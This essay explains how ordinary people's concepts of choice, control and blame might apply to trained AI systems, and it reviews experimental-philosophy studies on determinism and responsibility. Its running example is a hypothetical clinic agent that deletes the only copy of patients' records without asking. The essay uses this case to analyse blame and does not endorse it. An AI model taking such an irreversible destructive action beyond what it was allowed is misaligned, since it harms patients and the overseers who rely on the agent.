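# Folk concepts of choice and control applied to trained AI systems

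## Trained policies, determinism and blame: the basic ideas

A folk concept is a concept as ordinary people use it. Researchers infer it from people's judgments about particular cases, not from philosophers' views of what the concept ought to be. People use the folk concepts of choice and control to tell an act from an accident and to decide who deserves blame when something goes wrong. Experimental philosophy examines such concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes the field as "the study of folk judgments about philosophically relevant cases". Psychologists and philosophers have also asked people about choice and blame in cases involving robots and AI systems.

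Trained AI systems are an awkward case for the folk concepts of choice and control. Their behaviour has identifiable causes, since a company trained them. But nobody specified that behaviour directly, and a trained system does different things in different circumstances, which looks at least a little like choosing.

Suppose a medical clinic uses an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks without a person directing each step) to keep its file server tidy. One night the disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes a folder that nobody has opened for a year. The folder held the only copy of some patients' records. In the morning, one staff member says the agent was programmed to delete the folder, another says it was trained to, and a third says it chose to.

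The colleague who says "programmed" asserts only that people wrote instructions that led to the deletion. Listeners may also infer that a programmer wanted this sort of deletion and that the agent could have done nothing else. Neither follows, because programs with bugs do things nobody wanted, and a program can contain a line that makes it ask for permission in slightly different circumstances.

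"Trained" is more ambiguous. It implies that some process of adjustment gave the agent a tendency to do this kind of thing. People deliberately train a dog to sit, but a dog also learns to beg at the table because someone keeps feeding it there, even though nobody meant to teach it to beg. "Trained" can describe both cases, although it suggests that the behavior was intended.

To say that the agent chose is to assert, at a minimum, that it had more than one option in front of it and that something in the agent settled which one it took. The suggestion is that it weighed the options, meant to delete the folder and could have asked instead, so that perhaps it deserves some blame. (Making a choice and having a choice are different things, and the everyday word covers both.)

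All three colleagues could be right about the same deletion. "Programmed to" and "trained to" are determinism cues, which are phrases that say or suggest that earlier causes fixed a behaviour. Experimenters have tested whether such phrases change how people judge a machine.

### What a policy is

Training produces what engineers call a policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition, a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each possible action. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For the clinic's agent, s includes the state of the disk and the instructions it has received, and a could be deleting the folder or asking its owner first.

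Language models fit the same definition. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (roughly, the next word), and the model is the policy. An agent built on such a model deletes a folder by writing the delete command one token at a time.

A person can read a hand-written rule and see what the program will do. For example, the rule might be to delete any file that nobody has opened for a year if the disk is more than 90 per cent full. A trained policy has no such line to read, because its rule is encoded in the system's parameters. These are the numbers inside its neural network, often billions of them, and training changes them a little at a time.

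In training by examples, the simpler method, developers collect text that shows the conduct they want, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make each next token in that text more probable. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents reinforcement learning as a framework for making decisions in sequence when their consequences are uncertain and delayed. When the scores come from people comparing pairs of answers, training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of unfavoured ones (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

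None of this guarantees that the result is what anybody wanted. Patel gives the example of a human rater who unintentionally favours wordy answers. The model may then give overly long answers every time. In that case, people would have trained it to be long-winded, but not on purpose.

### Two actions, worked through

Give the clinic's agent just two options, deleting the folder and asking the owner. Its network assigns a score to each, and a standard formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

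P(delete) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of deleting − score of asking))

If the scores are equal, the gap is 0 and each action has probability 0.5. Training then rewards free disk space, using a simple textbook method with a step size of 0.2. If deleting earns one point more than the agent's average reward in one trial, the gap grows to 0.2 and the probability of deleting rises to 0.55. A second such trial widens the gap by slightly less, about 0.18, because the method makes smaller changes when the chosen action is already likely. After twenty-five such trials, the gap is about 2.2 and the probability is about 0.9.

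The agent's behavior then depends on how it turns these probabilities into actions. It may always take the most probable action, which Patel calls greedy decoding in language models. Or it may sample, which is like rolling a weighted die. Over a thousand identical nights, the greedy agent deletes the folder every time, while the sampling agent deletes it about nine hundred times and asks the other hundred or so. Engineers call the first policy deterministic and the second stochastic.

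If someone then adds a note to the folder that reads "Legal hold, do not delete," the parameters stay the same but the input changes, and the network may well score asking above deleting.

| Situation | Score gap (delete minus ask) | Chance of deleting when the agent samples | When it always takes the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.5 | A tie |
| After training | 2.2 | 0.9 | It deletes |
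| After training, with the note | −2.2 | 0.1 | It asks |

So "it was trained to delete the folder" is an incomplete explanation, because training gave the agent a tendency to delete folders in situations like that one, along with other tendencies for other situations. We can't tell from the arithmetic behind its scores whether the agent considered anything the way a person does.

### Determinism

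Philosophers use "determinism" for a much broader thesis, that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this thesis from predictability and fate, which people often confuse with it. A deterministic world could still be far too complicated for anyone inside it to predict. Fate is the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, which determinism doesn't imply. In a deterministic world, the clinic's folder disappeared because of the scores in the agent's network, and it would have survived if someone had left the note.

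A deterministic policy is different from a deterministic world. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action would do so even if physical events involved chance. Conversely, an agent that samples its actions may still be fully deterministic, because computers usually sample with a pseudo-random generator, a formula that returns the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A participant who reads that an AI system's behaviour is "random" or "determined" could take the word to describe either the policy or the world.

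Compatibilism is the view that free will and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that they cannot. (Strictly, free will and responsibility are separate questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) points out, someone might think free will perfectly compatible with determinism and still believe, on other grounds, that nobody is ever morally responsible.)

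The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out incompatibilists' two main arguments. In the first, controlling what you do means selecting among courses of action that are open to you. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one future open, so nobody has that control. In the second, controlling what you do means being the ultimate source of your actions. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for every action existed before the agent did, so nobody is the ultimate source of anything they do.

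One old compatibilist answer to the argument from alternatives is that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. A problem case is Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted it, but it is hard to believe that this option was open to her.

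Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require alternatives. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black will interfere with his deliberation if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the example relies on a hidden assumption. If Black can be certain what Jones will do because determinism holds, incompatibilists will not grant that Jones is responsible. If determinism does not hold, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Much of the dispute is about whether responsibility depends on what actually moved the agent or on what else the agent could have done.

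### Control, cause, blame and liability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), "free will" is the traditional name for "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Control is a broader notion, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a room but nobody credits it with free will. Many philosophers think the control that matters for responsibility is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to act differently when there is good reason to. Most also think a responsible agent must know what it is doing and which moral reasons bear on it.

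Causal responsibility requires much less than moral responsibility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Small children also cause damage for which nobody holds them morally responsible. Blame is a response, such as resentment or a reprimand, that may follow when people judge someone morally responsible for doing something wrong.

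Legal liability is also different, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes legal from moral responsibility. A liable party owes compensation or faces a penalty under the law. The clinic might have to compensate its patients even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy.

In the deleted-folder case, these judgments can apply to different parties. The agent caused the loss. An engineer may be at fault for rewarding only free disk space, and the manager may also be at fault for letting the agent delete files without keeping a backup. Participants in an experiment who are asked "Who is responsible?" can therefore give several honest answers, depending on which sense of "responsible" they have in mind.

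### How to read a vignette experiment

Most of the evidence about folk concepts comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and make judgments about it. Researchers write two or more versions that differ in one detail, such as "programmed to" or "trained to", and randomly assign each participant to read one. With enough participants, the groups will be similar on average in age, temperament and opinions about computers. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail caused the difference.

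Participants usually answer with ratings. They might see the sentence "The AI agent deserves blame for the loss" and mark a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The rating measures agreement with that sentence about that story, and is only indirect evidence of a person's theory of blame. Averages can also hide disagreement between participants, since a mean of 4 may come from a group that is all undecided or from one in which half answered 1 and half answered 7. Some researchers have participants rate each party separately, while others have them divide a fixed total of blame, so that assigning more to the engineer necessarily leaves less for the machine.

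An effect size expresses how big a difference is. The most common one in this kind of research, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If, to use made-up numbers, blame ratings average 4.6 after "trained" and 4.0 after "programmed", with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4, the groups overlap so much that a random person from the "trained" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "programmed" group only about 61 times in 100. Statistical significance, by contrast, concerns how surprising the difference would be if the wording had no effect, and in a very large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

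Researchers often use mediation analysis to study why a detail matters. Suppose they suspect that "programmed" lowers blame because it makes the agent seem to have less control. They ask participants to rate both control and blame. The wording lowers control ratings by 1 point, and among people who read the same wording, each extra point of control is associated with 0.3 points more blame. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, so they report that lower perceived control accounts for half of the 0.6-point drop in blame.

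The experiment alone does not establish that conclusion. It randomly assigned the wording people read, but not how much control they saw in the agent. According to *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), random assignment justifies the estimate of the wording's effect, but splitting that effect into paths requires the further assumption that the in-between variable, here perceived control, is as good as random too. That assumption is often false. For example, people who like machines may see more control in the agent and also blame it less. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists other possible problems. Control ratings may stand in for something correlated with them that nobody measured, such as how intelligent the agent seems, or people may already want to blame the agent and credit it with control as a result. According to *That's a Lot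 to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, comparing how well rival models fit the data cannot show which of them is right, so statistical fit cannot settle the direction of causation.

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends studying mechanisms through the design of the experiment. One way is to vary the suspected cause directly. Some participants read that the agent was "programmed" and others that it was "trained", and half of each group also learn that it was able to stop and ask. If the gap in blame between the two wordings is smaller among participants given that information, the result supports the idea that control matters. The support is only partial, because participants who learn that the agent could have asked may also assume other things about it, such as that it understood what was in the folder.

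## Making a choice and having a choice

Most people explain free will in terms of choice. In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, Monroe and Malle (2009) asked undergraduates at the University of Oregon to explain briefly what it means to have free will. Of the 180 students whose answers could be classified, 65 per cent mentioned a decision or choice, 33 per cent doing what you want, and 29 per cent acting without internal or external constraints. Hardly anyone mentioned causes. One student came closest to the uncaused will that scholars often attribute to ordinary people, describing a decision "completely untouched by outside factors".

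The same students then read that, according to neuroscientists, free will is a false impression and neural impulses cause all our behaviour. Of the 175 who responded, 49 per cent rejected the claim, 26 per cent accepted it and the rest wavered. Ninety-four students offered counterarguments, and just over half of them appealed to choice again. Most of those who did so asserted that people choose ("I can choose what I want to do") without explaining how choosing might work in a brain.

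Monroe and Malle conclude that the folk concept of choice is psychological. People think that to choose is to form an intention because of what you believe and want, and they have no particular view about the physical machinery underneath. The rival view is that the concept is metaphysical, so that a real choice would require a special feature of the universe, such as a gap in the chain of causes. If Monroe and Malle are right, learning that the world is deterministic shouldn't by itself persuade people that nobody chooses anything. Monroe and colleagues later compared the two views using human and robotic characters who differed in whether they could choose and whether they had a soul. According to In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*, the results favored the psychological view.

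Definitions are weak evidence about hidden assumptions, though. Someone with three lines to define free will may leave out causation because it didn't come to mind, and Monroe and Malle admit they can't rule this out. All their students also wrote the definition first, which may have made them think of the word "choice" before they saw the challenge.

The coding scheme is also a problem, because it puts "to have a choice in what you do" in the same category as "the ability to make your own decisions". If those phrases express different ideas, the 65 per cent figure combines answers of both kinds, and one of the ideas could be metaphysical after all.

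### Two phrases

A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint can truthfully say both that she decided to do it and that she had no choice. Shepard and O'Grady (2016) built four experiments around this difference between making a choice and having one in *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s)*.

In the first experiment, 60 Americans defined "making a choice" and "having a choice". Participants in all four experiments came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most definitions of each phrase mentioned options (92 per cent for "making a choice" and 81 per cent for "having a choice"). For making a choice, 58 per cent also mentioned evaluating the options and 30 per cent mentioned deciding or committing. One participant wrote "Assessing the available choices and then committing to a particular course of action". For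 having a choice, 55 per cent mentioned an ability and 28 per cent mentioned freedom.

Options can be open in two senses. Genuinely open alternatives are options that the agent could in fact have taken. Psychologically open alternatives are options that the agent believes are available and can weigh, whether or not they are available. The same options are usually open in both senses, so Shepard and O'Grady needed stories in which some options were open in only one.

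One of the stories is about Stephanie, a college student who often goes camping. A friend invites her on a departmental camping trip, and Stephanie says she will go. In one version, the trip is going ahead. In another, the trip has already been cancelled but neither Stephanie nor her friend knows it, so going is psychologically open to her but not genuinely open. In other versions, she turns the invitation down.

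Sixty participants each read eight stories of this kind and rated whether the character made a choice and whether the character had a choice, on a scale from 0 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Cancelling the trip did not change ratings of "made a choice" when Stephanie agreed to go, and lowered them only slightly when she declined. The average stayed within a point of the top of the scale in all cases. Ratings of "had a choice" fell a good deal whether she agreed or declined, but stayed above the midpoint of 3.5, so people still leaned towards saying she had one.

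The version where Stephanie declines is more informative for the debate about determinism than the one where she agrees to go and going turns out to be impossible. When she declines, she does the only thing she could have done, as every agent does if determinism is true. Participants still judged that she made a choice.

Perhaps people answered the two questions with different moments in mind. They might have judged the making at the moment Stephanie spoke, and the having later on, when she would have found out about the cancellation. Shepard and O'Grady therefore ran a small follow-up that asked explicitly about the moment when she agreed. The pattern was the same. (The paper gives the sample as 30 people, although its statistics imply 40.)

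In the third experiment, with another 60 people, the trip is off in every version, but in some versions Stephanie knows this, so going is no longer even psychologically open to her. This time, ratings of "made a choice" fell sharply. When Stephanie agreed to go on a trip she knew was off, the average rating was close to the midpoint, so participants as a group neither granted nor denied that she had made a choice. Ratings of "had a choice" also fell, but by less.

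The story's oddness may explain some of that drop. Nobody sincerely agrees to a trip they know isn't happening, so participants may have thought Stephanie was joking or being polite. In the less strange version, where she declines, the drop in "made a choice" was half as large, though still substantial.

### Frankfurt cases and manipulation cases

The camping stories leave room for an incompatibilist objection. The cancellation meant that Stephanie couldn't have gone on the trip, but she could still have decided differently and given her friend another answer. To rule out a different decision as well, Shepard and O'Grady turned to a kind of story that philosophers have argued about for decades.

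The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the common excuse "I had no choice" with the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) challenges this principle with the example of Jones and Black. A circumstance can make an action unavoidable without causing the person to do it. Frankfurt thought the principle seems true because whatever makes an action unavoidable usually also brings it about. When someone acts on a hypnotist's suggestion, for example, the suggestion both makes him act and rules out his doing anything else.

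In the version that Shepard and O'Grady used, Jones is in a voting booth, still debating whom to vote for. Without his knowledge, a neurosurgeon named Black, who supports Mayor Smith, has put a chip in his brain that monitors his brain activity. If the chip detects that Jones is about to decide against Smith, it will activate and ensure that he votes for Smith. Jones makes up his own mind to vote for Smith, so the chip stays idle.

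Jones could not have decided otherwise, because any move towards another decision would have set off the chip. But the chip did nothing, and without it Jones would have deliberated in the same way and cast the same vote for the same reasons. Frankfurt thought it unreasonable to excuse Jones because of a fact that played no part in what he did. He proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He also remarked that Black need not be a person, since a programmed machine or blind natural forces could play the same role.

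Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but we can also use his story to test the concept of choice. If choosing requires being able to decide differently, people should deny that Jones made a choice.

Shepard and O'Grady compared this story with a manipulation case, in which another agent arranges for someone to decide or act in a certain way. The two stories are identical up to the last step. In the manipulation case, Jones begins to lean against voting for Smith, the chip detects this and activates, and Jones votes for Smith because of the chip. Sixty participants read four stories of each type and gave the same two ratings.

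When the chip was idle, both ratings were above the midpoint, and "made a choice" was near the top of the scale. When the chip was active, "made a choice" fell well below the midpoint. This was the only kind of story in all the experiments for which people tended to say the character had not made a choice.

| What changes in the story | Drop in "made a choice" (Cohen's d) | Drop in "had a choice" (Cohen's d) |
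|---|---|---|
| The trip is secretly off; Stephanie agrees to go | None | 1.04 |
| The trip is secretly off; Stephanie declines | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Stephanie knows the trip is off; she agrees to go | 1.34 | 0.47 (agreeing and declining combined) |
| Stephanie knows the trip is off; she declines | 0.67 | Included in the figure above |
| The chip activates instead of staying idle | 4.46 | 0.77 |

An effect size of 4.46 is enormous for psychology, and means the ratings for the two stories hardly overlapped. People seem to think an agent made a choice as long as its own deliberation produced the decision, even if that deliberation could only have ended one way. They agree less that the agent had a choice when it lacks either a real alternative or one it believes it has.

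The ratings for "had a choice" under manipulation are puzzling, though. They did not differ reliably from the midpoint, so participants were more willing to say that the manipulated Jones *had* a choice than that he *made* one. Perhaps they were thinking of the other names still on the ballot.

It is also unclear why the manipulation had such a strong effect. Black has the same wishes and the same chip in both stories, so his wishes can't be the whole explanation. But when the chip is active, another person steers the vote, and the chip disrupts Jones's own deliberation (philosophers say that it bypasses him). Participants could have been reacting to either, and Shepard and O'Grady say that their experiments can't separate the two. A cleaner test would have Black change Jones's mind in a way that leaves his deliberation intact, for example by planting a false rumour about the other candidate.

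The samples were small, and all the participants were English speakers in the United States. Each participant also answered both "Did she make a choice?" and "Did she have a choice?" about the same story. Someone asked both questions in a row may assume that the researchers want different answers, which could exaggerate the contrast. I expect the contrast would survive if each participant saw only one question, but it would probably be weaker.

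### When brain chemistry rules out everything else

A larger set of experiments points the other way. In *Compatibilism and Incompatibilism in Social Cognition*, Turri gave 400 people a short story about a man who rolls a marble to the left across a table. Half read that the state of the man's brain made it "literally impossible" for him to roll it any other way, and the rest read that another way was equally possible. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that he "chose" to roll it left averaged 5.4 when he could have done otherwise and 2.7 when he couldn't. Replacing "chose" with "freely chose", or the man with a crow, made no difference.

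"He chose" sounds much closer to "he made a choice" than to "he had a choice", so on Shepard and O'Grady's findings, Turri's participants should still have agreed with it. Frankfurt's distinction suggests one explanation. Black's idle chip and the cancelled trip close off an option without producing what the agent does. In Turri's story, the state of the man's brain closes off the other options and, presumably, also produces the roll. The story doesn't describe him thinking about it, whereas Jones is shown debating with himself in the booth. A reader could easily conclude that brain chemistry caused the roll and the man's thinking played no part. This explanation would account for both sets of results, but no experiment here tests it directly.

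Whether people say someone made a choice also depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. In Turri's last experiment, a man walking through a park sees a small child struggling in a shallow pond. In the harmful version he can't rescue the child and doesn't, while in the helpful version he can't avoid rescuing the child and does. People tended to deny that the first man chose to let the child struggle (an average of 3.3), but they were at least open to saying that the second man chose to save the child (4.5). They also gave the rescuer almost as much credit when he couldn't have done otherwise as when he could, but mostly didn't blame the man who couldn't help.

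The evidence that participants saw a choice in the rescue is weak. Their average rating of 4.5 was not reliably above the scale's midpoint of 4, and the average was 3.9 among those who fully accepted that the rescue was certain. It is safer to say that a good outcome stops people from denying a choice than that it leads them to see one.

Participants also judged blame and choice differently in another of Turri's stories, about a man who fails to warn people in a park about his violent dog. When his brain made a warning impossible, participants clearly denied that he chose to stay silent (2.3), but their ratings of blame were close to neutral (3.8). So people who deny that someone made a choice don't necessarily absolve him of all blame.

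### Reasons as constraints

The example of the bank clerk at the start is still unexplained. Nothing physically stops her from refusing to hand over the money, and she knows she could refuse. Both kinds of alternative seem open to her, yet it is natural to say she had no choice.

In *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021) proposed that people see strong reasons as real limits on what someone can think. The paper describes two captains who hear a storm warning and turn back. The first has a sound ship and an unreliable weather station, and the second has a poor ship and a weather station that is rarely wrong. Only the first captain seems to have been free to carry on.

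To test the idea, they gave 939 adults stories about people in such situations and asked how easy it would be for the character to adopt a belief that went against the evidence, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Participants thought that doing this by reasoning would be harder when the evidence was strong (3.6) than when it was weak (4.3). If the character could instead take a pill to forget how reliable the evidence was, the strength of the evidence made no difference to the ratings. People apparently think you can choose to start reasoning but can't make it lead to whatever conclusion you like.

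*Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) extended this to intentions and actions. In one of its stories, a captain in a rickety boat has every reason to return to port because of a storm. When characters like him held a correct belief, in his case that the storm was dangerous, participants rated them as more able to intend the sensible action (6.2 out of 7) than the reckless one (4.6). When they held a foolish belief, in his case that the boat would be fine, the two ratings were nearly equal (5.6 and 5.5). The captain with the foolish belief therefore seemed to have more freedom, because he could either act on it or reconsider and drop it. A parallel study with foolish desires gave much the same result.

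Participants in these studies treated an agent who responds to very good reasons as less free in one respect. A sensible captain, for example, can't easily bring himself to intend something stupid. This makes it hard to simply equate control with responsiveness to reasons.

But participants were more divided than the averages suggest. When the character's beliefs were sensible, 31 per cent of responses gave the highest possible rating to his ability to act recklessly, and 15 per cent gave the lowest. Cusimano and colleagues estimate that about a third of participants deny that such situations constrain anybody. These people, who would say that the clerk had a choice as well as made one, may be relying on a rule of thumb that you can always choose, even with a gun to your head.

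### Two predictions for a trained machine

All the characters in these experiments were human except for Turri's crow and the robots in Monroe and colleagues' later study, so any application to trained AI systems is a prediction. Suppose researchers describe the clinic's file-keeping agent and add that it was trained to delete old folders when the disk is full. Given the distinction between making and having a choice, that added sentence could affect people's judgments in two ways.

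People might think that training removed the agent's other options but left its decision-making intact. They would then be less willing to say that the agent had a choice about the folder, but would still say that it made one. The ratings for Stephanie showed the same pattern when the trip was secretly off. This assumes that people think the agent weighs options at all, which is a separate question about the policy.

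Or they might take "trained" to mean that the agent was manipulated, with the company as Black and the training as the active chip. In that case they should deny that the agent made a choice and be doubtful at best that it had one.

Each prediction has some support. Training resembles the active chip and the brain chemistry in Turri's stories because, unlike an idle chip, it helps produce the behaviour it makes likely. But Black's chip overrides a decision that Jones was already forming. Training comes before the agent faces the folder and gives it the tendencies from which it acts, so there was no earlier inclination for the company to override.

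Researchers who ask only whether the agent had a choice will find it hard to tell which of these is happening, because both predict a lower rating. They would also need to ask whether the agent made a choice.

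## How determinism affects judgments about human agents

In Turri's stories, a single act, such as the roll of a marble, had no alternative. If determinism is true, no act has one, and philosophers have long disagreed about what ordinary people think this implies. Natural incompatibilism is the view that most people, before reading any philosophy, think determinism rules out free will and moral responsibility, and natural compatibilism is the view that most people think it doesn't. Robert Kane, himself an incompatibilist, wrote that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists until philosophers talk them out of it. Compatibilists have been just as confident that common sense supports their view.

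If most people are natural incompatibilists, a cue that an act was determined should by itself lower the blame they assign. If they are natural compatibilists, any drop in blame must come from something else that the cue's wording suggests to them.

### The supercomputer

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) ran the first systematic test in *Surveying Freedom*. They left the word "determinism" out of their stories because students in early surveys took it to mean something like "the lack of free will", so using it would have given participants the answer.

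In their best-known story, people in the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the whole future from those laws and the present state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most of the participants, undergraduates at Florida State University, thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to imagine that it existed anyway.

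Different students read versions in which Jeremy robs the bank, saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging, and each student answered one question.

| What Jeremy does | He acts of his own free will | He deserves blame or praise | He could have chosen not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | Not asked | 43% |

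These look like compatibilist answers, although each percentage comes from only 14 to 22 students. In the rescue story, most students credited Jeremy with free will and praised him while denying that he could have chosen otherwise, much as people do with Frankfurt's Jones. The robbery is harder to interpret because two thirds said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. They may have meant that he would have refrained if he had wanted to, which is true in a deterministic world, or they may never have accepted that his future was settled.

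Because predicting an action doesn't cause it, a reader could also think that the computer merely knew what Jeremy would freely do. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wrote a second story, about identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. Each twin later finds a wallet containing $1,000 and thinks about what to do. Fred keeps the wallet he finds, and Barney returns his. Of the students asked, 76 per cent said that both twins acted of their own free will, 60 per cent blamed Fred and 64 per cent praised Barney.

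The researchers also tried a version of the Jeremy story which said that it was "physically impossible" for him to do anything else, and they report the same trend. That is a surprising contrast with Turri's marble, where similar wording led people to deny that the man chose. (By contrast, when a pilot story had someone manipulate the agent's brain, almost everybody denied that he was free or responsible.)

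### Two universes

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that using stories about particular wrongdoers had obscured what people believe in theory. They asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, everything since the beginning is "completely caused by whatever happened before it", so when John decides to have French fries at lunch, his decision had to happen. In Universe B, everything except human decisions is caused this way. Mary also decides to have French fries, but given exactly the same past, she could have decided differently.

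More than 90 per cent of students thought our own universe was more like B. The researchers then asked one group the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who wants to be with his secretary and sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. In this group, 72 per cent said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

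These answers contradict each other, since Bill can't be responsible in a universe where nobody can be. They came from different groups, but Nichols and Knobe also explained the contradiction to 19 students and asked which claim they would keep. Ten kept the general principle and nine the judgment about Bill.

Nichols and Knobe tentatively favor the explanation that people have an incompatibilist theory but that anger at Bill stops them from applying it. To separate emotion from concreteness, they compared two particular offenders in Universe A, a man who stalks and rapes a stranger and a man who cheats on his taxes. A clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, while most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most said both could be.

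Emotion can't be the whole explanation, though. Jogging is unlikely to provoke anger, yet 79 per cent of Nahmias and colleagues' students said that Jeremy jogged of his own free will. Free will is a different question from full moral responsibility, and the two research teams also described determinism differently. The supercomputer story emphasises prediction, while the Universe A story emphasises that each decision "had to happen".

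The stories about Bill also differ in how much of his thinking they show. In the version with the fire, he decides murder is the only way, knows nobody can escape and plans a kind of alibi by leaving on a business trip. In a shorter version, he stabs his family so that he can be with his secretary, and only 50 per cent said he could be fully responsible. The abstract question doesn't describe anyone's thinking. Nichols and Knobe didn't design the stories to test this, and the wording of the questions also changed, but the results fall in the order we would expect if people hold an agent responsible when they can see his reasoning.

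The abstract result also appears outside Utah. Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility* (2014) describes a study in which Sarkissian and colleagues asked people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia directly about responsibility in a deterministic universe, instead of presenting a shocking crime. Majorities in all four places gave the incompatibilist answer. The answer is therefore not peculiar to American students, but it could still rest on a misunderstanding that people in all four places share.

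### Bypassing

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that it does. Their account of the "no" answer has four steps:

1. A participant reads that the past completely causes every decision.
2. She infers that what people think, want and decide makes no difference to what they do. They would end up doing the same thing regardless.
3. She reasons, sensibly, that nobody is responsible for behaviour that their own thinking doesn't affect.
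4. She answers that nobody in this universe is responsible.

The error is in step 2, which Murray and Nahmias call bypassing. In Universe A, the past produces John's lunch order through his hunger, his liking for fries and his decision. If he had wanted soup, he would have ordered soup. Nahmias says more generally in 3:16 AM's *questioning willusionism* that determinism makes the future depend on "what we do in the present". Someone who rejects responsibility because she thinks decisions have no effect is not rejecting it because of determinism itself. She might be a compatibilist if somebody cleared up the confusion.

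To test this, Murray and Nahmias gave some participants the description of Universe A and others a description of Universe C, which turns out the same way every time it is recreated from the same starting conditions. Both groups rated statements about free will, responsibility and blame, along with four about bypassing, such as that a person's decisions "have no effect on what they end up doing". Participants who saw more bypassing tended to see less freedom and responsibility (a correlation of −0.73). A mediation analysis suggested that perceived bypassing largely explained why the two descriptions drew different judgments about responsibility.

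They also tested this more directly by adding an explicit denial of bypassing to the description of determinism, and ratings of free will and responsibility went up. This is better evidence than the correlation because the test changes the suspected cause instead of only measuring it.

However, one of the four bypassing statements, that a person "has no control over what they do", is a poor measure. In *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, Björnsson and Pereboom (2014) distinguish two routes to the conclusion that free will is an illusion: either the will has no effects, or it has effects but doesn't give us enough control to count as free. Someone who takes the second route would agree, without confusion, that determined people have no control. The other three statements are harder to read this way, although a participant in a hurry might take "what a person wants has no effect" as a vivid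 way of saying that everything was already settled.

### Which judgment comes first?

Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, point out that people who read about a deterministic universe still say that volcanic eruptions there depend on earlier physical processes, that emotions affect facial expressions, and that a computer's programs and data affect what it does. Only human decisions seem to them to play no part in what happens. If people were confusing determinism with bypassing, they should make the same mistake in the other cases too.

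Rose and Nichols propose that Murray and Nahmias have the causal order backwards. On their account, readers who learn that a universe is deterministic conclude that nobody there has free will, and therefore agree that decisions have no effect. People don't expect volcanoes or computers to have free will, so learning about determinism doesn't change their judgments about these things. Murray and Nahmias's data can't rule this out, because their mediation analysis also worked when they ran it in the reverse order.

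Rose and Nichols then asked 60 people the same questions, some about Universe A and the rest about Universe B. If judgments about free will come first, then among people who give the same free-will rating, bypassing answers should not depend on which universe they read about. If judgments about bypassing come first, then among people who give the same bypassing answers, free-will ratings should not depend on the universe. The data fitted the first pattern well and the second badly.

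The model that fits better in this test can still be wrong. For instance, a general sense that Universe A is bleak and mechanical could lead people both to deny free will and to agree that decisions have no effect.

In the second experiment, each participant read one of three stories set in a deterministic universe, in which John decides to have fries, John adds 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocks over a tree. Participants rated a bypassing statement suited to their story on a scale from 1 to 7 and said whether the event happens in that universe at all.

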